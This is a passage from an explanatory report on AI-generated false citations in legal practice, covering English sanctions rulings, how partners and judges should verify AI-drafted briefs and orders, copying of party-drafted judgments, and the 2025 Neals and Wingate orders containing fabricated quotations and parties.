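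In both cases, a solicitor trusted legal research because someone else had supplied it, as Cranford and Lunsford did in Alabama. The court held that lawyers have a duty to check AI research whether they did it themselves or relied on someone else's. It compared relying on another person's research with relying on a trainee's work. Lawyers must check the research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments.

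The court listed the powers that judges have when a lawyer breaks these duties:

- criticising the lawyer publicly
- ordering the lawyer to pay costs, including costs that the misconduct wasted
- striking out the case
- referring the lawyer to a regulator
- starting proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison
- referring the lawyer to the police

A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true; carelessness is not enough. In the worst cases, where a lawyer deliberately uses false material to interfere with justice, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The court thought that public criticism, the mildest response, would rarely be sufficient by itself. A judge choosing among these powers should consider, among other things, how the false material got there, whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful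 explanation, and how much time and money other people lost.

The court also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and follows these duties when using AI. It didn't say what the measures should be, but warned that judges at future hearings of this kind would ask whether leaders had taken them. It had read plenty of guidance from regulators and concluded that publishing more would not solve the problem. On its face, requiring measures that ensure compliance is stricter than requiring "reasonable efforts", as the American rules do, because no managing partner can guarantee what every lawyer does. In practice, a judge will probably ask what the firm did besides circulating a policy. A good example of a practical measure is Amadigwe's instruction to his colleagues to check every citation that a barrister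 gives them.

### England since Ayinde

In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal applied the same principles to two more solicitors, both immigration lawyers, whose cases it heard in late 2025. One, Tahir Mohammed, had put emails explaining Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to improve them. He couldn't explain how an invented case name had ended up on the citation of a real employment case. The other, Zubair Rasheed, signed a claim form that cited false or irrelevant authorities. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*, he blamed a part-time trainee who had drafted the grounds without verifying the references. The judge held that it was no excuse that junior staff had done the work, the Law Gazette reports, and both solicitors face investigation by their regulator.

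The tribunal has also changed its forms. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that a lawyer must now confirm in a statement of truth that each authority exists, can be found at the citation given, and supports the proposition it is cited for. This promise is stricter than Rule 11's because the lawyer vouches for the result and not just for the inquiry. The third confirmation is the most useful because a lawyer can't honestly give it after checking only that a case exists. However, the form doesn't mention quotations, and it can't reveal a case that the lawyer should have cited but didn't.

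The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure in England and Wales, has considered whether the courts need new rules on AI. Its *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) aims to let the courts gain "maximum advantage" from the technology while preserving confidence in the law. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the council proposed that lawyers shouldn't have to disclose AI use in written arguments that name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. But lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The council took responses until 14 April 2026.

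The distinction between legal arguments and witness statements is a good one. A legal argument can be sound whoever drafted it, and any competent reader can test it against the cases, but a witness statement is evidence of what one person remembers, so a fluent rewrite can change its meaning in a way that no database search would reveal. For arguments, the proposal also avoids the main weakness of the Texas approach, because the proposal relies on a named person having checked the document, which is still informative when everyone uses AI.

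The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued further guidance on AI on 18 May 2026. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* warns that buying a specialised legal tool does not remove the need for supervision, citing another English case, *Cork v Smith*, as proof. Smaller firms that use free online tools face an even greater risk.

### A partner signs an associate's brief

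Suppose an associate at an American firm uses an AI tool to draft a 20-page brief that cites 30 cases, and a partner is going to sign it. The rules and the decisions together support a fairly definite answer about what the partner must do, though the rules don't settle every detail.

The partner has to read the whole brief, because she can't judge its arguments from a summary or the associate's assurance. She should also read the decisions on which the argument depends, perhaps six of the 30, and ask what the draft leaves out. Reading the draft won't reveal that, however carefully she does it. But an experienced partner may already know the leading cases, and she can search for later decisions that cite the six she has read, so Williams overstates the difficulty in arguing that a reviewer can find a missing case only by redoing the research.

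She can ask someone else, preferably someone who did not add them, to look up the other 24 citations. "Please check this" is too vague an instruction, as the experience of Greaves's associate in the mass layoffs case shows. The checker should open each case, compare every quotation word for word, and find the passage that supports the claim. The checker also has to do this after the last edit, or repeat it for anything that changed. If the checker misses something, the partner is still responsible, as the Delaware court told Rollo.

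She might open a few of the 24 herself to see whether the check was reliable. If the checker missed one false citation and she opens five at random, she has only about a 21% chance of finding it. Such a sample can expose a checker who did nothing, but it can't replace the check. If she finds even one false citation, she should have all 30 checked again.

The firm should keep a list of citations showing who opened each case, when, and on which page the supporting passage appears. It should also record which tool the associate used and for which parts of the draft. No American rule discussed here requires such a list, but it would help the partner show a judge that her inquiry was reasonable. A page number is better than a tick because the checker has to find the passage to fill it in. An AI tool could also fill in the page numbers, so the firm would have to forbid that.

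### How many false citations get through

The value of the check depends on how often the tool invents or misdescribes a case. Suppose each of the 30 citations has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so an unchecked brief has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. If a checker catches 80% of false citations, the chance that any given citation is false and gets through drops to 0.2%, and the brief's risk falls to about 6%. These rates and the lower one in the table are illustrative.

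| Chance that a citation is false | Risk for an unchecked brief | Risk after a check that catches 80% | How often the checker finds anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 6% | About 1 brief in 5 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.6% | About 1 brief in 42 |

At the lower rate, someone who checks one brief a week will go most of a year between discoveries. Bainbridge and Parasuraman would expect people to stop looking carefully under these conditions, so the 80% catch rate may fall. A lawyer who signs 50 such briefs a year without any check still has a 78% chance of filing at least one false citation, compared with 26% with a check that works at the 80% rate.

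A second checker who also caught 80%, independently of the first, would cut the risk at the higher rate from 6% to about 1.2%. Reviewers who rely on each other, as Lunsford relied on Reeves, won't achieve that reduction. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because false citations tend to come in groups, as they did in *Al-Haroun*. Fewer briefs than the table shows will therefore contain any, and those that do will often contain several.

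Nobody has good figures for the rate of false citations in briefs. Williams cites research in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial legal tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time. Opinion 512 cited the study of commercial tools in 2024, so the study's figures describe products that are now more than two years old. A wrong answer to a research question also differs from a false citation in a finished brief. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in citation errors across eight generations of ChatGPT.

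### Does checking use up the time AI saves?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency from AI correspondingly increases the need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. His formula, as given in eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), subtracts what verification requires, including time, skill and ethical attention, from the gains in efficiency.

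In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that lawyers have to check everything they produce because they must stand by its accuracy. AI models have no grasp of whether a statement is true, and users can't see how a model reached it. He adds that mistakes become more damaging the more people trust AI. He calls the claim a hypothesis and does not say that lawyers should never use AI.

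Much of the argument is persuasive, but it depends heavily on the word "correspondingly". The time needed to check a brief depends mainly on how many claims it makes, not on how quickly someone wrote it. Suppose that a lawyer working by hand spends five hours finding 30 cases, five reading them at ten minutes each, and five writing. An AI tool does the searching and writing in minutes, and she spends two hours editing. She still spends five hours reading the cases. The brief now takes seven hours instead of 15, even though she checked everything, because she would have had to read the cases anyway.

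The saving can still disappear if the tool makes it easy to add citations, because 48 extra ones would use up all eight hours. This is a realistic concern, since *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts are receiving more filings and that each filing contains more citations. The saving also shrinks if the draft is so poor that she has to replace cases and rebuild the argument around them.

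Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a Canadian practitioner's reply, rejects the paradox altogether. It argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior lawyers' memos and partners' drafts, and that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from nothing. It criticises Yuvaraj for having no data on how long lawyers spend on each task, for judging AI by general chatbots and outdated studies, and for overlooking human error. It also claims that many litigators cite cases they have never read, copying the citations from old templates or relying on published summaries.

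That last claim is hard to reconcile with the first. If lawyers already verify everything, checking an AI draft adds no new work. If many of them never read the cases, checking properly would add hours to what they do now, and Yuvaraj is right about them. But they would be spending those hours on a duty they had been neglecting, so it would be unfair to attribute the extra work to AI.

Another practitioner replied in the comments that a false case takes longer to check than a real one, because the lawyer has to keep searching until she is sure that it doesn't exist. In Ayinde, the opposing council's solicitor searched for the five cases, then brought in a barrister to help before accusing anyone. A lawyer who is about to sign has an easier job, because if she can't find a case after a few minutes, she can take it out without proving that it doesn't exist. So an invented case takes her less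 time to deal with before filing than it takes her opponent and the judge afterwards.

Neither side has timed lawyers at work, so how much time AI saves them is unknown. On the available evidence, the paradox looks most plausible for research on unfamiliar law and least plausible for editing, reorganising or shortening text that the lawyer has already verified.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now pay for checking because sanctions, malpractice claims and lost reputation make it more expensive not to. Simple arithmetic suggests that fines alone would not be enough. If the five hours of checking cost $1,500 and 1% of citations are false, checking lowers the risk of filing a false one by about 20 percentage points, so it is worth the money only if a false citation would cost the lawyer more than about $7,400. If 0.1% are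 false, the threshold is about $64,000. Even the lower figure exceeds the usual fines of $500 to $5,000. The calculation also assumes that somebody always notices the false citation; otherwise, fines would have to be even larger to justify checking.

Losing a client or a licence can cost far more than $64,000, which is probably why many lawyers do check. But Williams reports that Charlotin's database had passed 2,293 entries by mid-2026, more than three times its total at the end of 2025. Whatever the reasons for that growth, the threat of sanctions seems unlikely to have solved the problem.

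### Making each claim cheaper to check

Better tools could make checking faster. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which is about scientific papers, breaks the work into parts such as identifying a document's main claims, finding the evidence for each, and confirming that the evidence supports the claim. An author can organise this once, but without that help every later reader has to reconstruct it. The same is true of a brief. If a link to the right passage cuts the check from ten minutes to three, 30 citations take an hour and a half instead of five hours. The opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk each save three and a half hours as well.

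*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that AI research tools store an explicit link from each claim to its evidence and show how they handled conflicting sources. Critics object that constant checking makes a tool slower and more expensive to run, which is a minor drawback for legal work because a few extra seconds of computing cost much less than a lawyer's time. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system that examines the laws governing AI and keeps its evidence as passages from the original sources. The paper cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when they make verification easier, which would fit the poor results of explanations in the medical experiments.

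A more ambitious idea is to have software do the checking. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft legal claims and a separate program, following fixed rules, reject any that it can't verify. Mathematicians already work this way with proof checkers. The main difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that lawyers can often reasonably defend competing answers to a legal question. With a complete database, a program can settle whether a case exists and whether a quotation matches the text, but it can't settle as mechanically whether a decision supports an argument.

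Current checkers have this weakness. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI systems on 1,300 excerpts from briefs into which the researchers had inserted false citations. The best system scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about three false citations in ten. Every system had the most trouble detecting misrepresented content, and gaps in the page numbering of free legal databases made checking harder. A better system may well appear soon, but for now a firm can reasonably use such a checker to find errors before a person reviews the work, not to replace that review.

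Showing lawyers the supporting passage could also make them too trusting, as cited sources may have done with the physicians. A sentence from a judgment can look convincing even when it comes from a dissent, or from the judge's summary of an argument the court then rejected. A drafting tool should therefore open the full decision at the quoted sentence, so the lawyer can read the surrounding paragraphs without searching for them.

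## Judges who signed orders written by one side

The judge is the last person who can keep a false citation out of a ruling, yet judges sometimes sign rulings that one side's lawyer wrote. American courts call such a draft a proposed order. It may be a single sentence giving a party more time, or dozens of pages setting out the facts and the law. Long before lawyers had language models, appeals courts were reviewing cases in which judges had signed these drafts unchanged.

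### Why courts ask the winner to draft

*Memorandum from Hall to Liebman* advises lawyers who want to oppose the practice and describes how it commonly works in US federal trials without a jury. The judge announces who has won and asks that side's lawyer to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. The judge may then adopt them with minor changes, sometimes without formally giving the loser a chance to object.

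Judges let the winning lawyer draft the order mainly to save time. The lawyer already knows the evidence in detail, and a judge who doesn't have to write up one case can hear another. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) adds that judges often depend on lawyers' expertise in specialised fields. It also reports legal scholars in Calgary objecting that clients pay their lawyers for work the public already pays judges to do. The objection is fair for a long judgment, but it hardly matters for a one-line order that nobody opposes.

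Having the winning side draft the order becomes a problem when the facts are in dispute. A lawyer who knows she has won only needs to protect the result on appeal, so she has good reason to describe doubtful evidence as clear. Suppose the judge believed a witness on one point but had reservations about another. The draft may say only that the witness was credible, and once the judge signs it, the appeal court will take that as the judge's view.

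### Findings that are "formally" the judge's

In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co* (1964), which reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the government was trying to undo a gas company's purchase of a potential competitor. After the trial, the judge announced that the company had won and said he would not write an opinion. He told the company's lawyers to "prepare the findings and conclusions and judgment" and gave them twenty days. They submitted 130 findings of fact and one conclusion of law, and he apparently adopted them all word for word.

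The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the 130 findings were not the product of the judge's own mind, but held that they were still "formally his" and would stand if the evidence supported them. It found them less helpful than findings written by someone with no stake in the case. The Court went through the largely undisputed evidence itself, dismissed the findings on the central question as irrelevant, and ruled for the government.

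The Court also quoted J. Skelly Wright, an appeals judge, who had urged newly appointed judges to avoid "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". The federal rules require the judge to find the facts, partly because writing them down helps the judge to decide. Wright thought that a judge who hands over this task abandons a duty, and that the resulting findings are useless to an appeal court that wants to know why he decided as he did.

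The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) concerned a more careful judge. Phyllis Anderson, the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme, claimed that the city had rejected her because of her sex. After a two-day trial, the judge wrote a short memorandum explaining why Anderson had won and asked her lawyer to expand it into detailed findings. After the city objected at length and her lawyer replied, the judge issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft in organisation and content.

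The appeal court thought this way of preparing the decision justified close scrutiny, and it reversed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It said that even findings a judge copies verbatim are the court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are "clearly erroneous". The appeal judges must be firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake, and it isn't enough that they would have decided differently. If the evidence reasonably supports two views, the trial judge's choice between them stands.

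This rule gives a winning lawyer's draft considerable power. In Anderson's case, either candidate could reasonably have seemed better qualified, so the trial judge's view decided the case. Had the judge signed the lawyer's findings unread, the lawyer would in effect have made that choice, and the appeal court would have owed it the same deference. The justices didn't have to resolve this problem, because the judge had clearly done his own thinking. Their remark about verbatim copying therefore went further than the case required, but lower courts have followed it.

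### A reversal for copying an opinion

In *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed a ruling because the judge had adopted one side's draft wholesale. John Bright sued a Pennsylvania county, a city and several officials after a man on probation murdered his daughter. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Bright's unrebutted account, the judge indicated at a conference that he planned to do so. The conference was scheduled for 17 September 2003, nine days before Bright filed his response.

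The judge asked the defendants for a proposed opinion and order, which they submitted. He made minor edits to grammar and style and two substantive changes, deleting a sentence and adding a section that dismissed the claims against the killer. He kept a section that rejected Bright's state-law claims on a ground that none of the motions had raised. Bright said he had no chance to respond to the draft before it became the ruling, and the draft did not appear in the court's public file.

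The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit distinguished the case from *Anderson* because the judge had copied an opinion rather than findings of fact. It called opinions the "core work-product of judges" and said they give the parties tangible proof that a judge has wrestled with their arguments. It also saw no evidence that the judge had reviewed the case independently. The appeal judges could have decided the legal questions themselves, but they sent the case back so that Bright could have a proper decision from the trial court. The same judge took up the motions again that November in *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2004).

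Treating copied opinions more strictly than copied findings makes sense if the aim is to assure the loser of a fair hearing, but it is nearly backwards as a way of catching errors. Appeal judges can correct a copied legal argument without deferring to the trial judge, while a copied finding of fact is much harder to overturn. Bright himself almost overlooked the problem, raising the copying in a single footnote and spending the rest of his argument on the law.

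### The Canadian and English tests

The trial judge in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2013, copied most of his judgment from one side's submissions. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital and its staff. After a 30-day trial, the judge found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded about $4 million. York University reports that 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs (about 87%) came almost verbatim from the family's closing submissions, without attribution. The judge wrote 40 in his own words, and the other seven were a mixture.

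Two of three judges at British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because of the copying, but the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously overruled them. It presumes that judges have done their job, so a challenger must bring convincing evidence that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge "did not put her mind to" the facts, arguments and issues and decide them impartially and independently. Mondaq's *Please Don't Copy This Reasoning* lists what a court should consider, including the complexity of the case, what and how much the judge copied, and the role the copied text plays in the reasons.

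The trial judge passed this test because he had rejected some of the family's key arguments, awarded a different amount of damages from what they asked for, and stated his final conclusions in his own words. His failure to name his source mattered little. As the headnote in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013) explains, naming a source doesn't show whether the judge thought about the copied passage. Nobody expects a judgment to be original prose, so a judge who copies isn't taking credit for someone else's work as a student would be.

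The same court then overturned most of what the trial judge had decided. It cleared the hospital, the nurse and two of the three doctors, and upheld liability only against the obstetrician who had not properly warned the mother of the risks. For example, the trial judge had blamed the nurse for reacting too slowly, but no operating room with an anaesthetist was available in time, so a faster reaction would not have prevented the injury. The case shows that a judge can put his mind to the issues, as the law defines it, and still sign reasons with serious errors. It can't show that copying caused those errors, because judges who write every word themselves also make such mistakes.

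The judge in the English case copied more. A father and son, the Crinions, owed a trading firm more than €2 million and gave different reasons why they should not have to pay. The judge believed neither of them. He edited the Word file of the closing argument by the firm's barrister and issued it as his judgment. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism* (2013), the Crinions showed that 94% of the judgment came from that file.

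The Court of Appeal called the judge's copying "thoroughly bad practice" but dismissed the Crinions' appeal, because the judgment contained just enough of his own material to suggest that he had considered their case. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises the principle that a judge may make extensive use of one side's submissions, with acknowledgement, but must make clear that he has fully considered the other side's and reached an independent judgment. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, stressed that a judgment must explain to the losing party why they lost. He added that computers had made such copying both "seductively easy" and embarrassingly easy to prove.

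| Case | Taken from one side's text | What came before | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El Paso* (1964) | All 130 findings | A full trial | Copying not fatal; reversed on the merits |
| *Anderson* (1985) | A draft that the judge revised considerably | A trial, the judge's memorandum and the loser's objections | Trial judge's decision upheld |
| *Bright* (2004) | Nearly the whole opinion | A conference before the loser had responded | Sent back because of the copying |
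| *Cojocaru* (2013) | About 87% of paragraphs | A 30-day trial | Copying not fatal; most liability findings overturned |
| *Crinion* (2013) | 94% of the content | A full hearing | Upheld, with strong criticism |

The share of copied text doesn't predict the result in these five cases. The judge in *Bright* copied about as much as the judge in *El Paso*, but the *Bright* judge seems to have made up his mind before hearing from the losing side. The burden of redoing the work may also have mattered. Sending *Bright* back meant reconsidering some motions, whereas a new trial in *Cojocaru* would have put a disabled child's family through another month in court because of something the judge did.

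The high threshold for reversal means judges risk little by copying. In *Justice Shortchanged*, Chong argues that responsible judicial writing should be an ethical obligation, since a party is entitled to feel indignant when the judgment largely reproduces the opponent's prose, with or without attribution. Unlike reversal, an ethical rule would let a disciplinary body criticise the judge without making the winner fight the case again. But the rule would still have to distinguish lazy copying from the sensible use of a good draft. The Supreme Court of Canada attempted this distinction in a passage quoted in BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court*, saying that adopting one side's draft may be uncontroversial when the issues are clear, but that a complex dispute calls for the judge's own words.

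### Shahid v. Esaam

Unlike those judges, the trial judge in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 2025) relied on invented law. Karabin (2025) cites a legal commentator who observed that lawyers and judges had caught earlier fake cases before they did any real harm, but that this time a court had based its order on fake cases.

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and published a notice of the case instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, Nimat Shahid. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked it to reopen the case. She said she had moved to Texas after they separated and that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. If she was right, the court may have had no power to rule against her.

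Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. After a hearing, the judge relied on two of them in an order refusing to reopen the divorce. The Court of Appeals of Georgia wrote that the order "purports to have been prepared" by Lynch. The appeals court made no finding on who or what had put the fictitious cases in the order.

Shahid got the permission she needed to appeal. She pointed out that the two cases were fictitious and argued that this made the order void. Lynch's brief did not address the point. It replaced the two cases with others and cited 15 in all, of which seven were invented and four were real but irrelevant. One of the invented cases, *Miller v. Miller*, had a page reference that led to a real criminal appeal by a different Miller, so someone who only looked up the page would have seen a plausible name at the top.

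Lynch also asked for the cost of responding to the appeal, relying on another invented case. Georgia's courts had held for more than thirty years that the statute she cited does not allow such an award. The court fined her $2,500, the most its rules permitted, and ordered her to pay it to Shahid.

The appeal judges suspected that Lynch had used AI but admitted they could only speculate. They noted that 73% of the citations in her brief were bogus. They thought this was consistent with a general-purpose language model, because researchers had found such models wrong at least 75% of the time on questions about a court's main ruling. The comparison is weak because the researchers tested answers to questions, not briefs. The invented cases, which had plausible names and page numbers, are better grounds for the suspicion.

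The appeal judges set the order aside without asking whether the trial judge had considered the issues. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The fictitious cases rebutted that presumption. Because the defect was apparent on the face of the order, the judges said they could not meaningfully review the ruling, and they told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

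This was a sensible approach, because a test that looks only at how the judge reached a decision would miss a failure to check the order's legal basis. The trial judge may have listened carefully to both sides and honestly concluded that Esaam had searched hard enough for his wife, but the order would still have been unsound, because that basis did not exist.

Shahid waited about 20 months from her request to the ruling that gave her a new hearing, and she still had to argue that the divorce should be reopened. Judge Watkins, who wrote the opinion, named Lynch repeatedly but never named the trial judge. The court fined only Lynch, although the trial judge's signature gave the two fictitious cases legal effect.

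### From a party's draft to an AI draft in chambers

A judge who receives a proposed order knows which side wrote it and can expect it to favour that side. The court can also identify the lawyer who wrote it, and can question or fine her. If the judge shows the draft to the losing side, as happened in *Anderson*, that side has a strong motive to look for mistakes before the order is final.

An AI draft made in chambers need not favour either party, but no outside lawyer is responsible for it, and neither party sees it before it takes effect. In 2025, two federal judges, Neals and Wingate, issued orders containing errors from such drafts. A law clerk's draft also stays inside chambers, but the judge can ask the clerk about it. If the clerk used a language model and didn't open the cases, the judge may be relying on a check the clerk never made.

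The protections around a party's draft are easy to overrate. In *Shahid*, the false cases appeared in Lynch's response before the order, so the other side had an opportunity to look them up, but the opinion mentions no complaint about them until the appeal. Bright's opponent also drafted the ruling against him, and Bright had no chance to object.

The central question in *Cojocaru* also applies to AI, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A judge who lets a language model decide a case has failed to do the job just as clearly as one who lets the winning lawyer decide it. ABLawg (2012) notes that *Cojocaru* raised issues of bias that an Alberta copy-and-paste case, *University of Alberta v. Chang*, did not, because the copying in *Cojocaru* all came from one side. If an AI draft is even-handed, the concern about bias mostly disappears, but the question of whether the judge thought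 about the case at all remains.

It is much harder to prove that a judge did not do the work when the draft came from AI than when the judge copied one side's submissions. The Crinions could calculate the 94% figure because they had the barrister's file. The loser in a case with an AI draft has nothing to compare the judgment with and may not know that chambers used AI. Canadian law presumes that the judge did the work and makes the challenger prove otherwise, so the loser would almost always fail unless the draft contained an obvious mistake or someone in chambers disclosed how it was written.

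The signs of independent thought that saved the judgments in *Cojocaru* and *Crinion* are also weaker evidence when a language model can produce them. The appeal judges looked for passages in the judge's own words, a fair account of the loser's case, and arguments that the judge had rejected. A model asked for a balanced judgment will supply all of these in fresh prose. The English court told judges who borrow heavily to set out the losing side's case and give reasons for rejecting it. An AI draft could satisfy that instruction before the judge had read it.

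*Shahid* partly solves this problem, because an appeal court can set aside an order that rests on a fictitious case without investigating what the judge was thinking. This remedy works best when the cited case is invented. If the draft cites a real case but misstates what it held, the appeal court will probably treat that as an ordinary legal error and correct it, provided the loser notices and can afford to appeal. A misstated fact is worse, because in the United States it would get the same deference as a finding the judge had weighed carefully.

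The procedure in *Anderson* would help with both kinds of error. Before asking for a draft, a judge could write a short memorandum with the result and the main reasons, which would leave some evidence of who made the decision. The experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that this would not fully protect the judge from being swayed by a wrong draft. The judge could then send the draft to both sides for corrections before signing. This would add a week or two to each case and might prompt the loser to reargue everything, so it is probably worth doing only for rulings that decide something important.

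## Two US federal judges whose orders contained AI errors

On 23 July 2025 federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew a ruling from the public docket. The day before, lawyers for the losing side in each case had told them that the rulings contained false quotations and other fabrications. Someone in each judge's chambers had used a language model. In October the judges explained what had happened in letters to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then published. The letters are the main evidence of how the rulings came to be issued with these errors, although neither judge wrote under oath.

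### The CorMedix opinion

Shareholders were suing the drug company CorMedix in New Jersey, alleging that it had lied about one of its products. The company asked Neals to dismiss the case, and on 30 June 2025 he refused. On 22 July its lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to tell Neals that his opinion misreported three earlier cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Lichtman did not ask him to reconsider. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the letter in detail.

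| Earlier case | What Neals's opinion claimed | What the court had decided, according to Lichtman |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* | The court applied the "core operations doctrine", which lets judges assume that a company knew about problems with its main products | It rejected that argument and dismissed the complaint |
| *In re Intelligroup* | Executives made false statements by signing certifications while they knew of serious control failures | It dismissed the suit and did not infer knowledge from the certifications |
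| *Stichting v. Verizon* | Internal emails and memos supported a finding that the defendants knew | It dismissed the suit and did not discuss emails or memos |

All three mistakes presented a company's win as a win for its shareholders, and Neals had ruled for the shareholders. If each error had been equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour the shareholders one time in eight, so the pattern may be chance. A model might also produce this pattern if someone asked it for cases supporting a conclusion, but nobody has published the prompts.

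A search for the case names would not have exposed the first two errors, because both decisions are real. The error in the third citation would have taken longer to sort out, because the opinion placed that decision in a New York federal court in 2021, while Lichtman thought Neals might have meant a New Jersey decision from 2025.

The opinion also attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. In one, the chief executive claimed to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These inventions were arguably worse than a false citation, because the central question in the case was whether the company had lied in its statements to investors.

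By then, shareholders suing another biopharmaceutical company had cited the opinion to support their claims. After the other side pointed out some of the errors, the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation.

In his letter, Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern, who had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke a chambers policy against using generative AI to research or draft opinions, and the intern's law school also had a strict ban. Neals had given his staff the chambers policy only orally, and he has now put it in writing for all clerks and interns. He added that the opinion was an early draft that had not been through his usual review and reached the docket by mistake. In a footnote to his final opinion, Neals wrote that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention ChatGPT there.

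### The Mississippi restraining order

Wingate, a judge since 1985, was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On Sunday 20 July 2025 he issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly until the judge can consider it more fully. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, an appeal court later found these errors in it:

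- 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case
- two officials as defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles
- a claim, without evidence, that the law had already led three universities or colleges to cancel programmes
- four phrases in quotation marks, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law
- declarations from four people who were not in the record and might not exist

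Most of the errors in lawyers' briefs concerned other cases, while these concerned the case before the judge. Anyone who compared the order with the first page of the complaint would have seen that the order listed the wrong plaintiffs. Some of the wrongly listed plaintiffs are real organisations, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). A model might name such groups because they are likely opponents of the law, and they would look plausible to a reader who had not opened the case file.

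At least two of the inventions mattered legally. Plaintiffs seeking a restraining order must show that they face harm a later judgment could not repair. Cancelled programmes and sworn witness statements are the sort of evidence they would use to show this.

The state pointed out the errors on 22 July, in a motion that the plaintiffs did not oppose. The next day the court removed the order from the docket and posted a corrected one. The new version was stamped as filed on 20 July but its signature was dated 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The state then asked Wingate to restore the original. News From The States reports that the state's lawyers expected an appeal and wanted the appeal judges to have a complete record.

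Wingate refused on 1 August. He called the mistakes "clerical" and relied on Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He said no further explanation was warranted.

He did explain in October, after Grassley wrote to him. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. He said the draft then reached the docket by mistake, before his chambers had reviewed it, and that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the legal reasoning or the result. That is a strange word for including four witnesses who may not exist, because a clerical mistake is normally something like a wrong date or a missing word.

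Wingate's reasons for hiding the original were a little better. He thought a flawed order would confuse people and that litigants without lawyers might cite it. He also pointed out that the docket recorded the replacement, so the backdated stamp did not conceal that an earlier version had existed. But the public could no longer read that version. The state had asked him to restore it as a superseded order, and that label would have dealt with his worry about people citing it.

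### Did either judge read the draft?

Both judges used the same sentence about their withdrawn orders: "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Their descriptions of the usual multilevel review and citation-checking tools also match almost word for word. They wrote to the same official a day apart, so they may have shared an adviser or a template. The explanation may still be true, but the letters are weaker evidence for it than two independent accounts would be.

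Neither Neals nor Wingate said whether he had read the draft before it took effect, or who put it on the docket. If the drafts skipped every level of review, the judges presumably did not review them either. In that case, Mississippi had to obey an order whose text Wingate had not approved. If he had read it, he failed to notice that it included plaintiffs who were not in his case. *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, a later Senate Judiciary Committee press release, states that the judges approved the orders, but their letters do not make this clear.

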